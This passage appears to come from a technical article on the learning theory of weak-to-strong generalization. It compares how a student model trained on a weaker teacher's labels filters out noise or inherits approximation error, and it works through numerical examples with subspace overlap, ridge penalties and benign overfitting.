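The bound in Dong and colleagues' paper is weaker because it multiplies the fraction by $n/(n-d_w-1)$. In the example it gives 0.86 and only 0.07. The extra factor appears because the paper measures the teacher's variance on the $n$ inputs it was trained on, where the variance is $\sigma^2 d_w/n$, or 0.005 in the example. The variance is about twice that on inputs the teacher has not seen. The slides for Dong and colleagues' conference talk use the larger figure, which is better for comparison with the student because the student is trained on the teacher's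 predictions for new inputs.

### Low dimension and low overlap

Dong and colleagues emphasise that the student often has a lower dimension than the teacher and that the two subspaces may overlap little. These conditions have different effects, but they are easy to confuse because the overlap can never exceed the student's dimension. A student with fewer dimensions than its teacher therefore always has an overlap below $d_w$, which produces some gain. The next table shows how the effects differ. The teacher still has dimension 200 and a variance of 0.0101, and the numbers of labels and the noise are the same as before.

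| Student dimension | Overlap | Student variance | Baseline variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.00054 | 0.00053 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0051 | 0.0033 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0101 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.0101 | 0.0303 |

In the second row, the student's subspace lies entirely inside the teacher's. The student halves the teacher's variance because it can reproduce noise in only half as many directions. The baseline still does better, as it always does in this case, because it fits the same 100 directions directly, without the extra uncertainty in the teacher's 200 weights. A low student dimension is enough to produce a gain, but it does not by itself give the developer a reason to use a teacher.

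The student in the third row has as many dimensions as the teacher, but its variance is less than a tenth of the teacher's because the overlap is low. The student's dimension still affects the small fraction of noise that the student inherits outside the shared directions. A developer can reduce that fraction by collecting more unlabelled inputs, but has no comparable way to reduce the noise in the shared directions.

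In the last row, the teacher's subspace lies inside the student's, the reverse of the second row. The student can reproduce everything the teacher does, so it filters nothing out and the gain is zero for any number of weak labels. The student still beats the baseline by a factor of three, because the baseline fits 300 dimensions to 400 noisy labels, which works poorly, while the teacher had to fit only 200 dimensions. A student can therefore beat the baseline without improving on its teacher.

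With plenty of weak labels and negligible approximation errors, PGR is therefore high when the overlap is a small share of the teacher's dimension, and the outperforming ratio is high when the overlap is a small share of the student's dimension. In the first row, PGR is high but the outperforming ratio is not. The overlap of 10 is only 5% of the teacher's 200 dimensions, so the student removes about 95% of the teacher's variance. But it is half of the student's 20 dimensions, and a 20-dimensional model learns so well from 400 correct labels that the teacher is of no use.

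### Adding weak labels or correct labels

More weak labels reduce only the noise from outside the shared directions. In the worked example with an overlap of 10, the student's variance falls from 0.0024 with 500 weak labels to 0.0015 with 1,000 and 0.0007 with 5,000. With 50,000 it would be 0.00052, just above the floor of 0.00050 set by the shared directions.

The shared and unshared directions contribute equally to the variance when N is about $d_s(d_w/o-1)$, which is 1,900 for an overlap of 10. Well beyond that point, extra weak labels have little effect. For an overlap of 90, the two contributions are equal at an N of only 122, so almost any realistic unlabelled dataset is already large enough to get the full benefit. If the overlap were zero, there would be no floor, and the variance would keep falling in proportion to 1/N.

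Adding correct labels makes the teacher more accurate, which in turn makes the student more accurate. If noise were the only source of error, the student's advantage over the baseline would grow too, and the outperforming ratio in the worked example would rise towards 100/13.8, or about 7.2. But real models also have approximation error, which extra labels do not remove. Suppose the teacher's approximation error is 0.0002, the student inherits all of it, and the strong model's features can express the task exactly. With an overlap of 10 and 5,000 weak labels, the formulas give the following errors.

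| Correct labels | Teacher | Student | Strong baseline | PGR | Outperforming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0410 | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 93% | 2.2 |
| 400 | 0.0103 | 0.0009 | 0.0033 | 93% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 92% | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 75% | 0.9 |

The student improves in every row, but its relative advantage eventually shrinks. With 5,000 correct labels, there is little noise left to filter, and most of the student's error is the 0.0002 it inherited. The strong baseline doesn't have this error and overtakes the student. In this theory, weak-to-strong training is therefore most useful when correct labels are scarce or noisy.

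In the paper, Dong and colleagues derive lower bounds for both measures that first rise and then fall with the number of correct labels. Writing D for the bracket in the student's variance, and $\rho_w$ and $\rho_s$ for the two approximation errors, both bounds peak at

$$n = d_w + 1 + \sqrt{\frac{(d_w+1)\,D\,\sigma^2}{\rho_w+\rho_s}},$$

which is about 573 in the example. For the outperforming ratio the rise is real, as the table shows. A teacher with barely more labels than dimensions has very unstable weights, and the baseline, which has fewer dimensions to fit, suffers less. For PGR, the initial rise comes from measuring the teacher's variance on its own training inputs. Measured on new inputs, PGR in this example only falls.

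### With a penalty on large weights

Dong and colleagues extend the analysis to least squares with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), with separate penalties for the teacher and student. Their bound on the student's error uses the variance-weighted overlap tr(Σ_sΣ_w) instead of the overlap dimension. The bound also depends on $\varrho_w$ and $\varrho_s$, the squared sizes of the weights each model needs to express the correct function. Both are small when the function lies mostly along high-variance directions.

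Their conference slides give an upper bound on the student's error that, apart from a constant, is the cube root of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s\Sigma_w)\,\varrho_s\varrho_w}{nN}.$$

This cannot be right as a general statement. With n fixed, the bound goes to zero as N grows, as if unlimited weak labels could make up for any amount of noise in the teacher. But more weak labels do nothing about noise in shared directions. A later correction of the proof removes the product nN. With the best choice of the two penalties, the corrected bound is

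$$\text{error} \le \frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma^2\varrho_s\varrho_w\,C_N}{n(1-\sqrt{\eta})^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad C_N = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s\Sigma_w)+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w)}{N}.$$

Here η is the number of features divided by n, and the derivation lets both grow together while η stays below 1. As in the unpenalised theorem, one part of $C_N$ comes from overlap and does not shrink as N grows, while the other falls as 1/N. Low overlap therefore still helps. But because this is an upper bound with a cube root, it is less informative about the size of the effect. Halving the bound requires eight times as many correct labels, and the actual error may fall faster.

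The penalty also matters independently of overlap. If the teacher's penalty is too weak, the teacher fits too much noise, and a student with a better-chosen penalty can correct some of the resulting error. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists this as one of three ways a student can outperform its teacher. The second is a student penalty that suits the task better. The third requires a nonlinear model, in which the student combines easy components learned from the teacher with harder features from its own pretraining.

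*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about noise for models whose features are random. When variance dominates the teacher's error, a suitably chosen student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. For some tasks, the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the teacher's variance does not fall at all. This gain requires the teacher to be the richer model, which roughly means that it fits more detail. That condition is stricter than the one in the theorem on overlap, where a student with as many dimensions as its teacher can still gain a great deal if they share few of them.

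### Recognising a car by its logo or its design

Dong and colleagues illustrate the result with a task in which the models must identify the make of a car. The student's features capture the logo, and the teacher's remaining features capture the rest of the car's design. The teacher's errors about the design act like random noise for a student that uses only the logo, and this noise averages out with enough photographs.

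Taken literally, the example conflicts with the theorem's other assumptions. If the logo and the design each reveal a car's make, then the logo features and the design features must be correlated, because every Toyota has both a Toyota logo and a Toyota design. They would be uncorrelated only if we attached logos to cars at random, and then at most one of the two could reveal the correct make.

The general argument is short. Let S be the variance of the correct values across inputs. The best linear function of the student's features accounts for $S-\rho_s$ of this variance, and the best linear function of the teacher's features accounts for $S-\rho_w$. If the two subspaces have zero overlap, these functions account for separate parts of S, so together they cannot account for more than S itself. Hence

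$$(S-\rho_s)+(S-\rho_w)\le S, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad S\le\rho_s+\rho_w.$$

The theorem assumes that $\rho_s+\rho_w$ is much smaller than the noise variance σ². With zero overlap, the signal the models are supposed to learn would therefore have to be much smaller than the noise.

The overlap can still be low. If both models express a single numerical target exactly, that target is a direction in both subspaces, so the overlap is at least 1. In the worked example, an overlap of 1 would give the student a variance of about 0.00025, a fortieth of the teacher's. If each model can account for only 90% of the target's variance, their best predictions have a correlation of at least 0.8, and the overlap is still at least 0.64. Tasks with more outputs need more shared directions. If two models can both identify ten makes of car from their features, their overlap is at least 9.

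Their simulation uses the dimensions and noise level of the worked example, and its signal is negligible. The correct values have a variance of only about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for the noise. A model that predicted zero for every input would have an error of about 0.0003, less than half the student's error in the example with an overlap of 10. The simulation can therefore check the variance formula, but not whether a student with so little overlap learns anything useful about the task.

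The car example is more accurate if logo and design stay correlated and the noise comes from another feature. Suppose annotators wrongly marked several cars with sunroofs as Toyotas in the teacher's labelled photographs. The teacher then gives sunroofs too much weight. If sunroofs are about equally common across makes, they have almost no correlation with any logo in the larger set of photographs, and the student learns very little of this mistake. But if the noise makes the teacher give too much weight to Toyota styling, the mistake correlates with the Toyota logo. The student can then reproduce it from logos alone, and more photographs will not remove it.

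## How the student inherits what the teacher cannot represent

Besides noise, a teacher has approximation error, meaning its weak labels omit whatever part of the task its features cannot express. Xue and colleagues find that the student inherits the part of this omission that its own features could have expressed.

Suppose a film's rating is the sum of three independent scores, for plot, acting and soundtrack, each with variance 1. The teacher's features capture only the plot score, while the student's capture the plot and acting scores. All the models have plenty of data.

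| | What its predictions reflect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | plot | 2 |
| Student | plot | 2 |
| Strong ceiling | plot and acting | 1 |

The weak labels vary only with the plot, so the student gives its acting feature a weight of zero. The strong ceiling uses both the plot and the acting. The student misses the soundtrack because its own features don't represent it, and the acting because of its teacher. The prediction gap, the mean squared difference between the student's and the ceiling's predictions, includes only the error that comes from the teacher. Here it equals the variance of the acting score, which is 1.

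### Principal part and remainder

The simple picture of a projection breaks down when a model has more features than training inputs, as real models often do. Xue and colleagues handle this by splitting each model's representation into two parts. The principal part consists of directions that the training sample measures reliably. The remainder consists of all other directions. Their theorem applies if, with high probability, both models meet the following conditions:

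- In the principal part, the covariance of the features and their correlation with the labels are nearly the same in each sample as in the whole population.
- Within each sample, the remainders of different inputs are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, or else too small to matter.
- The remainders of the n inputs that trained the teacher are nearly perpendicular to those of the N inputs that train the student.
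- The remainder has little variance in any single direction across the population.
- The features and labels do not grow without limit as the samples grow.

The first condition also makes label noise negligible, because it requires the teacher to have enough labels for the noise to average out. The teacher in the earlier worked example, with 200 dimensions and 400 labels, has far too few. Dong and colleagues instead assume that noise remains and approximation errors are negligible, so the two theories describe different sources of error.

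Representations with a low intrinsic dimension, defined here as the trace of the covariance divided by its largest eigenvalue, are one kind that qualifies. If the representations are bounded and this ratio is small enough relative to the sizes of both samples, the whole representation is principal. This holds for any number of features, even if there are more features than inputs.

The other main example is the spiked covariance model described earlier, which has k strong features of variance 1 and a huge number of weak features that share a total variance of σ². (In this section, σ² no longer stands for label noise.) The k strong features form the principal part. N must be much larger than k², the number of features must be much larger than N², and σ² can grow no faster than N. With 100 million weak features and σ² = 10, each input's remainder has a squared length of about 10, but the inner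 product of two inputs' remainders is typically about 0.001. Xue and colleagues also show that weak random features of this kind can be added to a low-dimensional representation without violating the conditions.

The split depends on both the model and the amount of data. A direction measured poorly with 1,000 inputs may be measured reliably with a million.

### Why the remainder acts like a penalty

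The kernel matrix of a model has one row and one column for each of the N inputs, and each entry is the inner product of two inputs' representations. Penalised least squares needs nothing else from the features to determine its predictions on those inputs. For a list of labels z and a penalty β, the predictions are

$$\frac{1}{N}K\Big(\frac{1}{N}K+\beta I\Big)^{-1}z.$$

K is the sum of a principal kernel, computed from the principal parts alone, and a kernel computed from the remainders. In the spiked example, the second kernel has entries of about σ² on the diagonal and almost zero elsewhere. Dividing it by N gives roughly γI, where γ = σ²/N. Inside the inverse, γI is added to the penalty term βI, so the remainders raise the penalty from β to β + γ. With N = 1,000 and σ² = 10, γ is 0.01. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) uses the same equivalence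 in reverse for ordinary regression, treating the explicit penalty as extra variance in the weak directions.

Xue and colleagues use this to define a matrix that describes what the student can express. With $K_s$ for its principal kernel,

$$P_s=\frac{1}{N}K_s\Big(\frac{1}{N}K_s+(\beta_s+\gamma_s)I\Big)^{-1}.$$

$P_s$ is a softened projection. It removes any pattern that the principal features cannot produce, and it multiplies a pattern with variance λ by λ/(λ + β + γ). If β + γ is 0.01, $P_s$ keeps 99% of a pattern with variance 1 but half of one with variance 0.01. As β + γ goes to zero, $P_s$ becomes the ordinary orthogonal projection.

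$P_w$ is the corresponding matrix for the teacher, also computed on the N inputs. In the theorem's statement, the teacher's γ comes from those N inputs too, but in the proof it comes from the n labelled inputs. The proof's version is correct because the labelled inputs determine the teacher's weights. If n is a fifth of N, the remainder's penalty on the teacher is five times as large as the stated formula implies.

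### The theorem

Let y be the list of correct labels for the N inputs. The main theorem is

$$\text{prediction gap}=\Big\|P_s\,(I-P_w)\,\frac{y}{\sqrt N}\Big\|^2\pm o(1),$$

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as the samples grow.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. It starts with the correct labels, divided by √N so that the squared length is an average over inputs. Multiplying by $I-P_w$ removes the part of the labels that the teacher's principal features can express, which leaves approximately the teacher's errors. Multiplying by $P_s$ then keeps the part of those errors that the student's principal features can express. In the film example, y is the sum of all three scores. Multiplying by $I-P_w$ removes the plot score, and multiplying by $P_s$ removes the soundtrack score, leaving the acting score.

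The proof uses the fact that fitted weights are linear in the labels, which means that training on the sum of two lists of labels gives the sum of the weights learned from each list. The ceiling and the student have the same features, inputs and penalty, and their labels differ by the teacher's errors. The difference between their weights therefore equals the weights the strong model would learn if trained on the teacher's errors alone. The prediction gap is the mean square of that model's predictions on new inputs.

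The teacher's errors on the N inputs are close to $(I-P_w)y$, because its predictions on inputs it has not seen come almost entirely from its principal features. If the strong model trains on any list of labels z, the mean square of its predictions on new inputs is about $\|P_sz\|^2/N$. The strong model may use its remainder to fit z in training, but the remainder of a new input is nearly perpendicular to those of the training inputs, so this part of the fit has almost no effect on new predictions.

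The theorem can distinguish a gap of 0.3 from one of 0.1 when the samples are large enough. But because it does not give the size of the vanishing term for a given sample size, it is of little use for comparing two pairs of models whose gaps are both close to zero. It also requires the correct labels y, although Xue and colleagues derive a label-free metric from the same two matrices.

### From the prediction gap to the student's error

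The prediction gap measures the harm done by weak supervision, but a developer cares about the student's total error. The two are almost equal when the ceiling's predictions are nearly correct. Xue and colleagues consider this plausible for a superhuman model, which might perform perfectly if anyone could give it correct labels.

With an imperfect ceiling, the errors often add up:

$$\text{student error}\approx\text{prediction gap}+\text{ceiling error}.$$

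In the film example, the rule gives 1 + 1 = 2. It is a version of Pythagoras' theorem, because the ceiling's error is orthogonal to everything the student's features can express, including the difference between the student and the ceiling. The rule requires the principal features to have variances of similar size and the total penalty β + γ to be much smaller than those variances. A large penalty pulls the ceiling's predictions towards zero, so part of the ceiling's error lies in directions the student's features can express.

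Without those conditions, the triangle inequality still gives an upper bound,

$$\sqrt{\text{student error}}\le\sqrt{\text{prediction gap}}+\sqrt{\text{ceiling error}}.$$

If the prediction gap is 0.09 and the ceiling error is 0.04, their sum is 0.13, but the upper bound is (√0.09 + √0.04)² = (0.3 + 0.2)² = 0.25, nearly twice as much.

### From an error of 0.4 to an error of 0.16

In the film example the student gains nothing. Xue and colleagues give another example in which it corrects more than half of the teacher's error. The correct label y is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance 1. The student's main feature is y itself. The teacher's main feature mixes y with an unrelated Gaussian variable ζ, also with variance 1:

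$$q=\sqrt{h}\,y+\sqrt{1-h}\,\zeta.$$

Here h is the share of the feature's variance that comes from the label. Both models also have many weak random features, which make up their remainders.

The weak label is the best prediction of y from q, √h·q, which equals $hy+\sqrt{h(1-h)}\,\zeta$. For h = 0.6, this is about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. The student fits these labels with its feature y. Since ζ is unrelated to y, the best weight is 0.6.

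| | Part from y | Part from ζ | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label | 0.6y | 0.49ζ | 0.60 |
| Teacher's error | 0.4y | −0.49ζ | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 |
| Student's prediction | 0.6y | none | 0.36 |
| Student's error | 0.4y | none | 0.16 |

The teacher's error has two parts. It underestimates the size of y by 40%, and the student copies this part because 0.4y is a multiple of its main feature. The teacher also adds 0.49ζ, which the student drops because nothing in its principal part varies with ζ. In general, the teacher's error is 1 − h and the student's is (1 − h)². Since the ceiling has zero error, the PGR is h, or 60% here.

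The variable ζ is a fixed property of each input, such as a film's running time, rather than label noise. The teacher's features mix this property with the one they should measure, and more correct labels would not help the teacher separate the two.

The error that the student inherits in this example is unusually mild. Its predictions are too close to zero but always have the right sign, so it would make no mistakes if it only had to tell positive labels from negative ones, while the teacher would get about 78% right. In the film example, the student's error comes from ignoring the acting altogether, not from scale, and it would classify films as above or below average no better than its teacher does.

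No student could do better than (1 − h)² under the same conditions. To see why, suppose the correct labels y have variance 1, the student's principal features can express them exactly, and penalties are negligible. The teacher's predictions are a projection of y, so they are orthogonal to the teacher's errors, and the component of those errors along y has length equal to the teacher's mean squared error, here 0.4. The student can express y, so it copies at least this component, and its own error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. Its error is also never above 0.4, because its errors are a projection of the teacher's and a projection cannot make a vector longer. The student in the example reaches 0.16 because y is its only principal feature. If ζ were a second principal feature, the student would copy both parts of the teacher's errors and have the same error as its teacher.

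Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find the same lower limit for networks with one layer of random, untrained features, where the teacher's only weakness is that it has too few features. The student's error is at least the square of the teacher's when the correct labels have a mean square of 1, and for some tasks the student comes within a constant factor of that limit. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* finds that a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows, even when the teacher's error comes mainly from bias rather than variance.

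### Benign overfitting

In the example, the student reproduces the weak labels almost perfectly during training, including the 0.49ζ, but predicts 0.6y on new inputs. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits the errors in its training labels but still predicts well on new inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the term "benign interpolation" instead, since "overfitting" normally implies poor predictions.

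The weak random features let the student fit the ζ part of the weak labels. Suppose there are 1,000 weak labels and 100 million weak features with a total variance of 10. Each input has a remainder that is almost perpendicular to all the others. To match a weak label that is 0.3 above 0.6y, the student adjusts its weights along that input's remainder until the prediction rises by 0.3, which barely changes its predictions on the other 999 inputs. With an explicit penalty of 0.0001, the student fits about 99% of the ζ part, and its mean squared training error is about 0.00002.

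A new input has its own remainder, which is nearly perpendicular to all 1,000 tags. Each memorised adjustment shifts the new prediction slightly in a random direction, and together they add about 0.24 × 1,000/100,000,000, or 0.0000024, to the mean squared error. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in ordinary regression, where replacing one training example can noticeably change the fitted model, but mostly in directions that contribute little to its average error.

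The remainder also adds γ = 0.01 to the penalty, which shrinks the weight on y. This second effect can do more harm than the first. If the teacher also trains on 1,000 labels and has a similar remainder, the shrinkage happens twice, so the student's weight falls from 0.600 to about 0.588 and its error on new inputs rises from 0.160 to 0.170.

That loss is small, but it grows with the variance of the remainder. If the total variance of the student's weak features were 1,000 and the teacher stayed as it was in the table, γ would be 1 and the student's weight would be only 0.3. The student would still match the weak labels almost perfectly in training, but its error on new inputs would be 0.7² = 0.49, higher than the teacher's 0.40. The errors also do not simply add up in this case. The ceiling predicts 0.5y and has an error of 0.25, and the prediction gap is only 0.2² = 0.04. Their sum is 0.29,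 but the student's error is 0.49, exactly the upper bound from the triangle inequality. A student can therefore have a small prediction gap and still have a large error if the ceiling's error is also large.

Since the remainder already supplies a penalty, the best explicit penalty may be zero or negative. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) shows that a negative penalty can help when the variances drop sharply and then level off, provided the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. The variances in the spiked example follow this pattern, and a negative β would cancel part of γ there.

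The general result of Xue and colleagues assumes that the student's remainders are very nearly perpendicular and equal in length, that its explicit penalty is much smaller than γ, and that its ceiling is nearly perfect. If the prediction gap is also clearly smaller than the teacher's error, the student fits almost any weak labels in training yet is more accurate than the teacher on new inputs.

It is unclear how often real models meet these conditions. The toy example requires many more features than the square of the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is well over a million, far more than the few thousand features in a typical final layer. A model with billions of weights has enough gradient features, but this alone does not make the remainders perpendicular. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks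 concern data with far more dimensions than examples, while data of fixed dimension are often more realistic.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) had already proved that benign overfitting can produce weak-to-strong gains in a classification task with spiked features. In its model, the student has all of the teacher's features and can imitate it perfectly, so comparing feature subspaces would predict no gain. But the student's features vary more along the direction that determines the correct label. When many sets of weights fit the weak labels exactly, training picks the smallest, which favours that direction. With enough weak labels, the student becomes almost perfectly accurate, even though its teacher is barely better than guessing. With too few, the student does no better than guessing. In some cases, the strong baseline does no better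 than guessing either.

Nonlinear models can behave similarly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a nonlinear student trained until it fits scarce weak labels almost perfectly. Whether the overfitting is benign or harmful depends on a threshold that combines the number of weak labels with the signal-to-noise ratio.

### Explanations that need the student to underfit

In other theories the student outperforms its teacher because it fails to fit some of the weak labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the observation that an input with a wrong weak label often has many neighbours with correct ones. A neighbour might be a paraphrase of the same review. If the student gives similar inputs the same answer, it cannot copy a mistake on one review without contradicting the correct labels on its paraphrases. For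 a student that always treats neighbours alike, their bound is

$$\text{student error}\le\text{disagreement with the teacher}+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{3c}{2}\Big),$$

where α is the teacher's error rate and c measures how well connected the correctly and wrongly labelled inputs are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the same idea.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher that only counted the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. On negative reviews, the teacher's error rate was 11%. The student disagreed with 12% of the weak labels and had an error rate of at most 4% over five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher's error rate was 33%, and the student's worst run was no better, at 35%.

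Xue and colleagues slightly overstate their objection that this theory attributes the correction of errors solely to underfitting and so overlooks benign overfitting. The disagreement in the bound is averaged over the whole population, not the training sample, so the bound allows for a student that memorises its training labels and departs from the teacher on new inputs. In the 0.16 example, the student's mean squared disagreement with the teacher is nearly zero in training and 0.24 on new inputs. Any student that outperforms its teacher must disagree with it on new inputs, whether or not it fit its training labels closely.

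The example also works without overfitting. If there are far more weak labels than features, the student no longer has a private tag for each input and cannot match the ζ part even in training. It still learns a weight of about 0.6 on y, and its error is again 0.16. Underfitting and benign overfitting can lead to the same result because in both cases the student's features contain no information about ζ that carries over to new inputs. However, when the numbers of labels and features are similar and the penalty is very small, the student amplifies the ζ part on new inputs, just as it can amplify label noise.

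Some students have to underfit to outperform their teacher. In the networks that Oliveira and Paquette analyse, the student trains on unlimited data and is wide enough to express the teacher's whole function, including its mistakes. If it trains for long enough, it becomes a copy of the teacher. It outperforms the teacher only if training stops after it has learned the correct pattern, which has high variance in the student's features, and before it has learned the low-variance patterns that make up many of the teacher's mistakes.

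## When a difference between the two representations helps and when it hurts

The two mechanisms seem to imply opposite choices of teacher. In the theory of Dong and colleagues, the gain grows as the overlap shrinks, so a teacher with features unlike the student's is better. In the theory of Xue and colleagues, the student does best when the teacher's features cover whatever the student's can express, which favours a similar teacher.

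The two theories conflict partly because they measure different things. Low overlap raises the gain, while good coverage lowers the prediction gap, and a student can have both a large gain and a large error. Each theory also omits the error that the other describes, so comparing them requires a formula that contains both errors.

### Both kinds of error in one calculation

The following calculation is an idealisation that appears in neither paper. The target function f lies inside the student's feature subspace, neither model has a penalty on large weights, and there are so many weak labels that the student inherits noise only in the shared directions. Let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be the orthogonal projections onto the teacher's and the student's subspaces. The teacher has learned $P_wf$, the best approximation to f that its features allow, plus a random error with variance t along each of its $d_w$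 directions. With o for the overlap dimension and ‖·‖² for the mean square over inputs, the errors are

$$\text{teacher error}=\|(I-P_w)f\|^2+t\,d_w,$$

$$\text{student error}=\|P_s(I-P_w)f\|^2+t\,o,$$

$$\text{gain}=\|(I-P_s)(I-P_w)f\|^2+t\,(d_w-o).$$

The student's error is the part of the teacher's error inside the student's subspace, and the gain is the part outside that subspace. If t is zero, only the approximation error remains, as in Xue and colleagues' theorem. If the teacher can express f exactly, only the noise remains, as in Dong and colleagues' theorem.

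For Gaussian features, t is $(\sigma^2+\rho_w)/(n-d_w-1)$, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The teacher's approximation error $\rho_w$ is added to σ² because the part of the target that the teacher's features miss acts like extra label noise while the teacher trains.

### One feature each

Suppose each model has a single feature. The student's feature is the target itself, with variance 1, and the teacher's feature has a squared correlation of h with it. The overlap dimension is then h, and the formulas reduce to

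$$\text{student error}=(1-h)^2+th,\qquad \text{gain}=(1-h)(h+t).$$

Setting t = 0 and h = 0.6 gives the earlier example, where the teacher's error was 0.4 and the student's was 0.16. The next table uses t = 0.2, which is roughly the value for a teacher with 52 correct labels and a noise variance of 10, since its approximation error would add at most 0.02.

| Overlap h | Teacher error | Student error | Gain | PGR |
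|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |

The gain is largest at h = 0.4, but the student's error is lowest at h = 0.9, where the gain is only 0.11. A developer who chose the teacher with the largest gain would get more than twice the lowest possible error. Choosing by PGR would select a different teacher, with h of about 0.67 and a student error of 0.24. The gain is a poor way to choose a teacher because a teacher with a higher h makes fewer errors, which leaves the student less to correct.

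Lower overlap helps the student only slightly in this example. The best overlap is 1 − t/2, which gives an error of t − t²/4 (0.19 here), compared with t (0.20 here) for a teacher that has exactly the student's feature. Below h = 0.8, the student does worse than it would with that teacher. If t were 2 or more, the best overlap would be zero, only because the weak labels would be so noisy that the student would do best to learn nothing from them.

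### Which directions the models share

Unlike a teacher with one feature, a teacher with many features can differ from the student without missing any of the target. Suppose the student has five feature directions, one of which is the target, with variance 1. Each teacher in the next table also has five, and t is 0.02.

| Teacher's five directions | Overlap | Teacher error | Student error | Gain |
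|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five of the student's | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The target and four that the student lacks | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The student's other four and one that it lacks | 4 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| Five that the student lacks | 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The second teacher satisfies both theories because it covers the target and its remaining features are unlike the student's. The last teacher has the lowest overlap and produces the largest gain, but its student learns nothing about the target. Its overlap is only 1 lower than the second teacher's, yet its student's error is 50 times as large. A difference between the models therefore helps when it is in directions irrelevant to the task, and hurts when the teacher lacks a direction required for the task.

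Even the second teacher's gain of 0.08 overstates the benefit of its four extra directions. If a teacher's only feature were the target, it and its student would both have an error of about 0.02. The gain would be zero, but the student would be just as good as the second teacher's student. The extra directions add noise that the student then removes. They may do slight harm, because a teacher with more dimensions needs more correct labels to reach the same t.

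### When the student cannot represent the target

So far the student's features could express the target exactly, which is rarely true of real models. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an identity that does not need this assumption. Write g for the function that the teacher has learned, e = g − f for its error, and $\rho_s=\|(I-P_s)f\|^2$ for the student's approximation error. If the student fits unlimited weak labels by plain least squares, it predicts $P_sg$, and

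$$\text{student error}=\rho_s+\|P_se\|^2,\qquad \text{gain}=\|(I-P_s)e\|^2-\rho_s.$$

The identity holds for any target and any teacher, whether the teacher's mistakes come from noise or from missing features. The student's error is $P_se-(I-P_s)f$. These two terms are orthogonal, so the student's mean squared error is $\|P_se\|^2+\|(I-P_s)f\|^2$. Subtracting this from the teacher's mean squared error, $\|P_se\|^2+\|(I-P_s)e\|^2$, gives the gain.

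The gain is the error that the student filters out minus the student's own approximation error, so it can be negative. The film ratings, with their three independent scores of variance 1, can show this too. This time the teacher's features capture plot and acting, and the student's capture acting and soundtrack. The teacher misses only the soundtrack, so its error is 1. The student can't express the plot, and the weak labels contain nothing about the soundtrack, so it learns only the acting and has an error of 2. It filters out none of the teacher's error and has an approximation error of 1 from missing the plot, so the gain is −1.

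Dong and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulation. Their student usually beat its teacher when the label noise had a variance of 0.01. When they lowered the variance to 0.0004, about the size of the two models' combined approximation error, the student could do worse than its teacher. The teacher's features in this simulation cover some parts of the target that the student's miss. When there is little noise to filter out, missing those parts can hurt the student more than filtering helps it.

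The teacher's accuracy alone does not determine whether there is a gain. Li and Cai prove that, if the subspaces have enough dimensions, a teacher with a mean squared error of $E$ can produce any gain from $-\rho_s$ to $E-\rho_s$, depending on how much of the teacher's error lies inside the student's subspace. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

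This matters when a developer trains the student on a weighted average of several teachers' labels. Suppose two teachers make uncorrelated errors and the student can represent the target.

| | Error inside the student's subspace | Error outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The most accurate average of the two teachers gives teacher 1 a weight of 0.2 and teacher 2 a weight of 0.8. A student trained on it has an error of 0.154. The best weights for the student are 0.96 and 0.04, which reduce its error to 0.0096. Li and Cai show that the ratio between two such errors can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that a third objective, maximising the gain, can lead to a student arbitrarily worse than the best one.

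### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) had already related the gain to the misfit, the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions. If the student can represent the target and chooses from a convex set of functions, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. For a linear student the two are equal, which also follows from the identity, because the misfit is $\|(I-P_s)g\|^2$, and this equals $\|(I-P_s)e\|^2$ if f lies in the student's subspace.

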